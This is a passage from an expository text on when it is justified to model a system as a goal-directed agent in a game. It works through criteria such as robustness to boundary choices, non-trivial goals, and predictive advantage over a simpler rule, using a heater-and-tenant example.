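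2. Do the predictions survive small changes of boundary? If A uses a timer to operate the heater, it shouldn't matter whether we count the timer as part of A. Small changes are not always harmless. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that an artificial agent's best policy can depend on where we draw its boundary, which might, for example, include or leave out its random number generator. If the predicted equilibrium changes, the modeller should find out which boundary predicts better, or report both results.
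3. Does each goal rule anything out? A non-trivial agent has to respond to changes, but its goal should also explain more than one kind of behaviour. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives the example of an animal that seeks food in many different ways, which may have nothing in common except their goal. A tenant who wants to be warm might also close a window or put on a jumper. The supposed goal of a wired heater, to be on, explains nothing except that the heater is on.
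4. Does the game predict better than a model without agents? The alternative should be a serious competitor, such as a rule that runs the heater below 22.75 degrees outside and the cooler above 17.25. This rule matches the tenants' equilibrium in all weather and is simpler than the game. But if electricity becomes four times as expensive, the game predicts that A will stop using the heater above 22 degrees, while the rule predicts no change. If A knows about the new price and the heater still runs at 22.5 degrees, the rule without agents is the better model.
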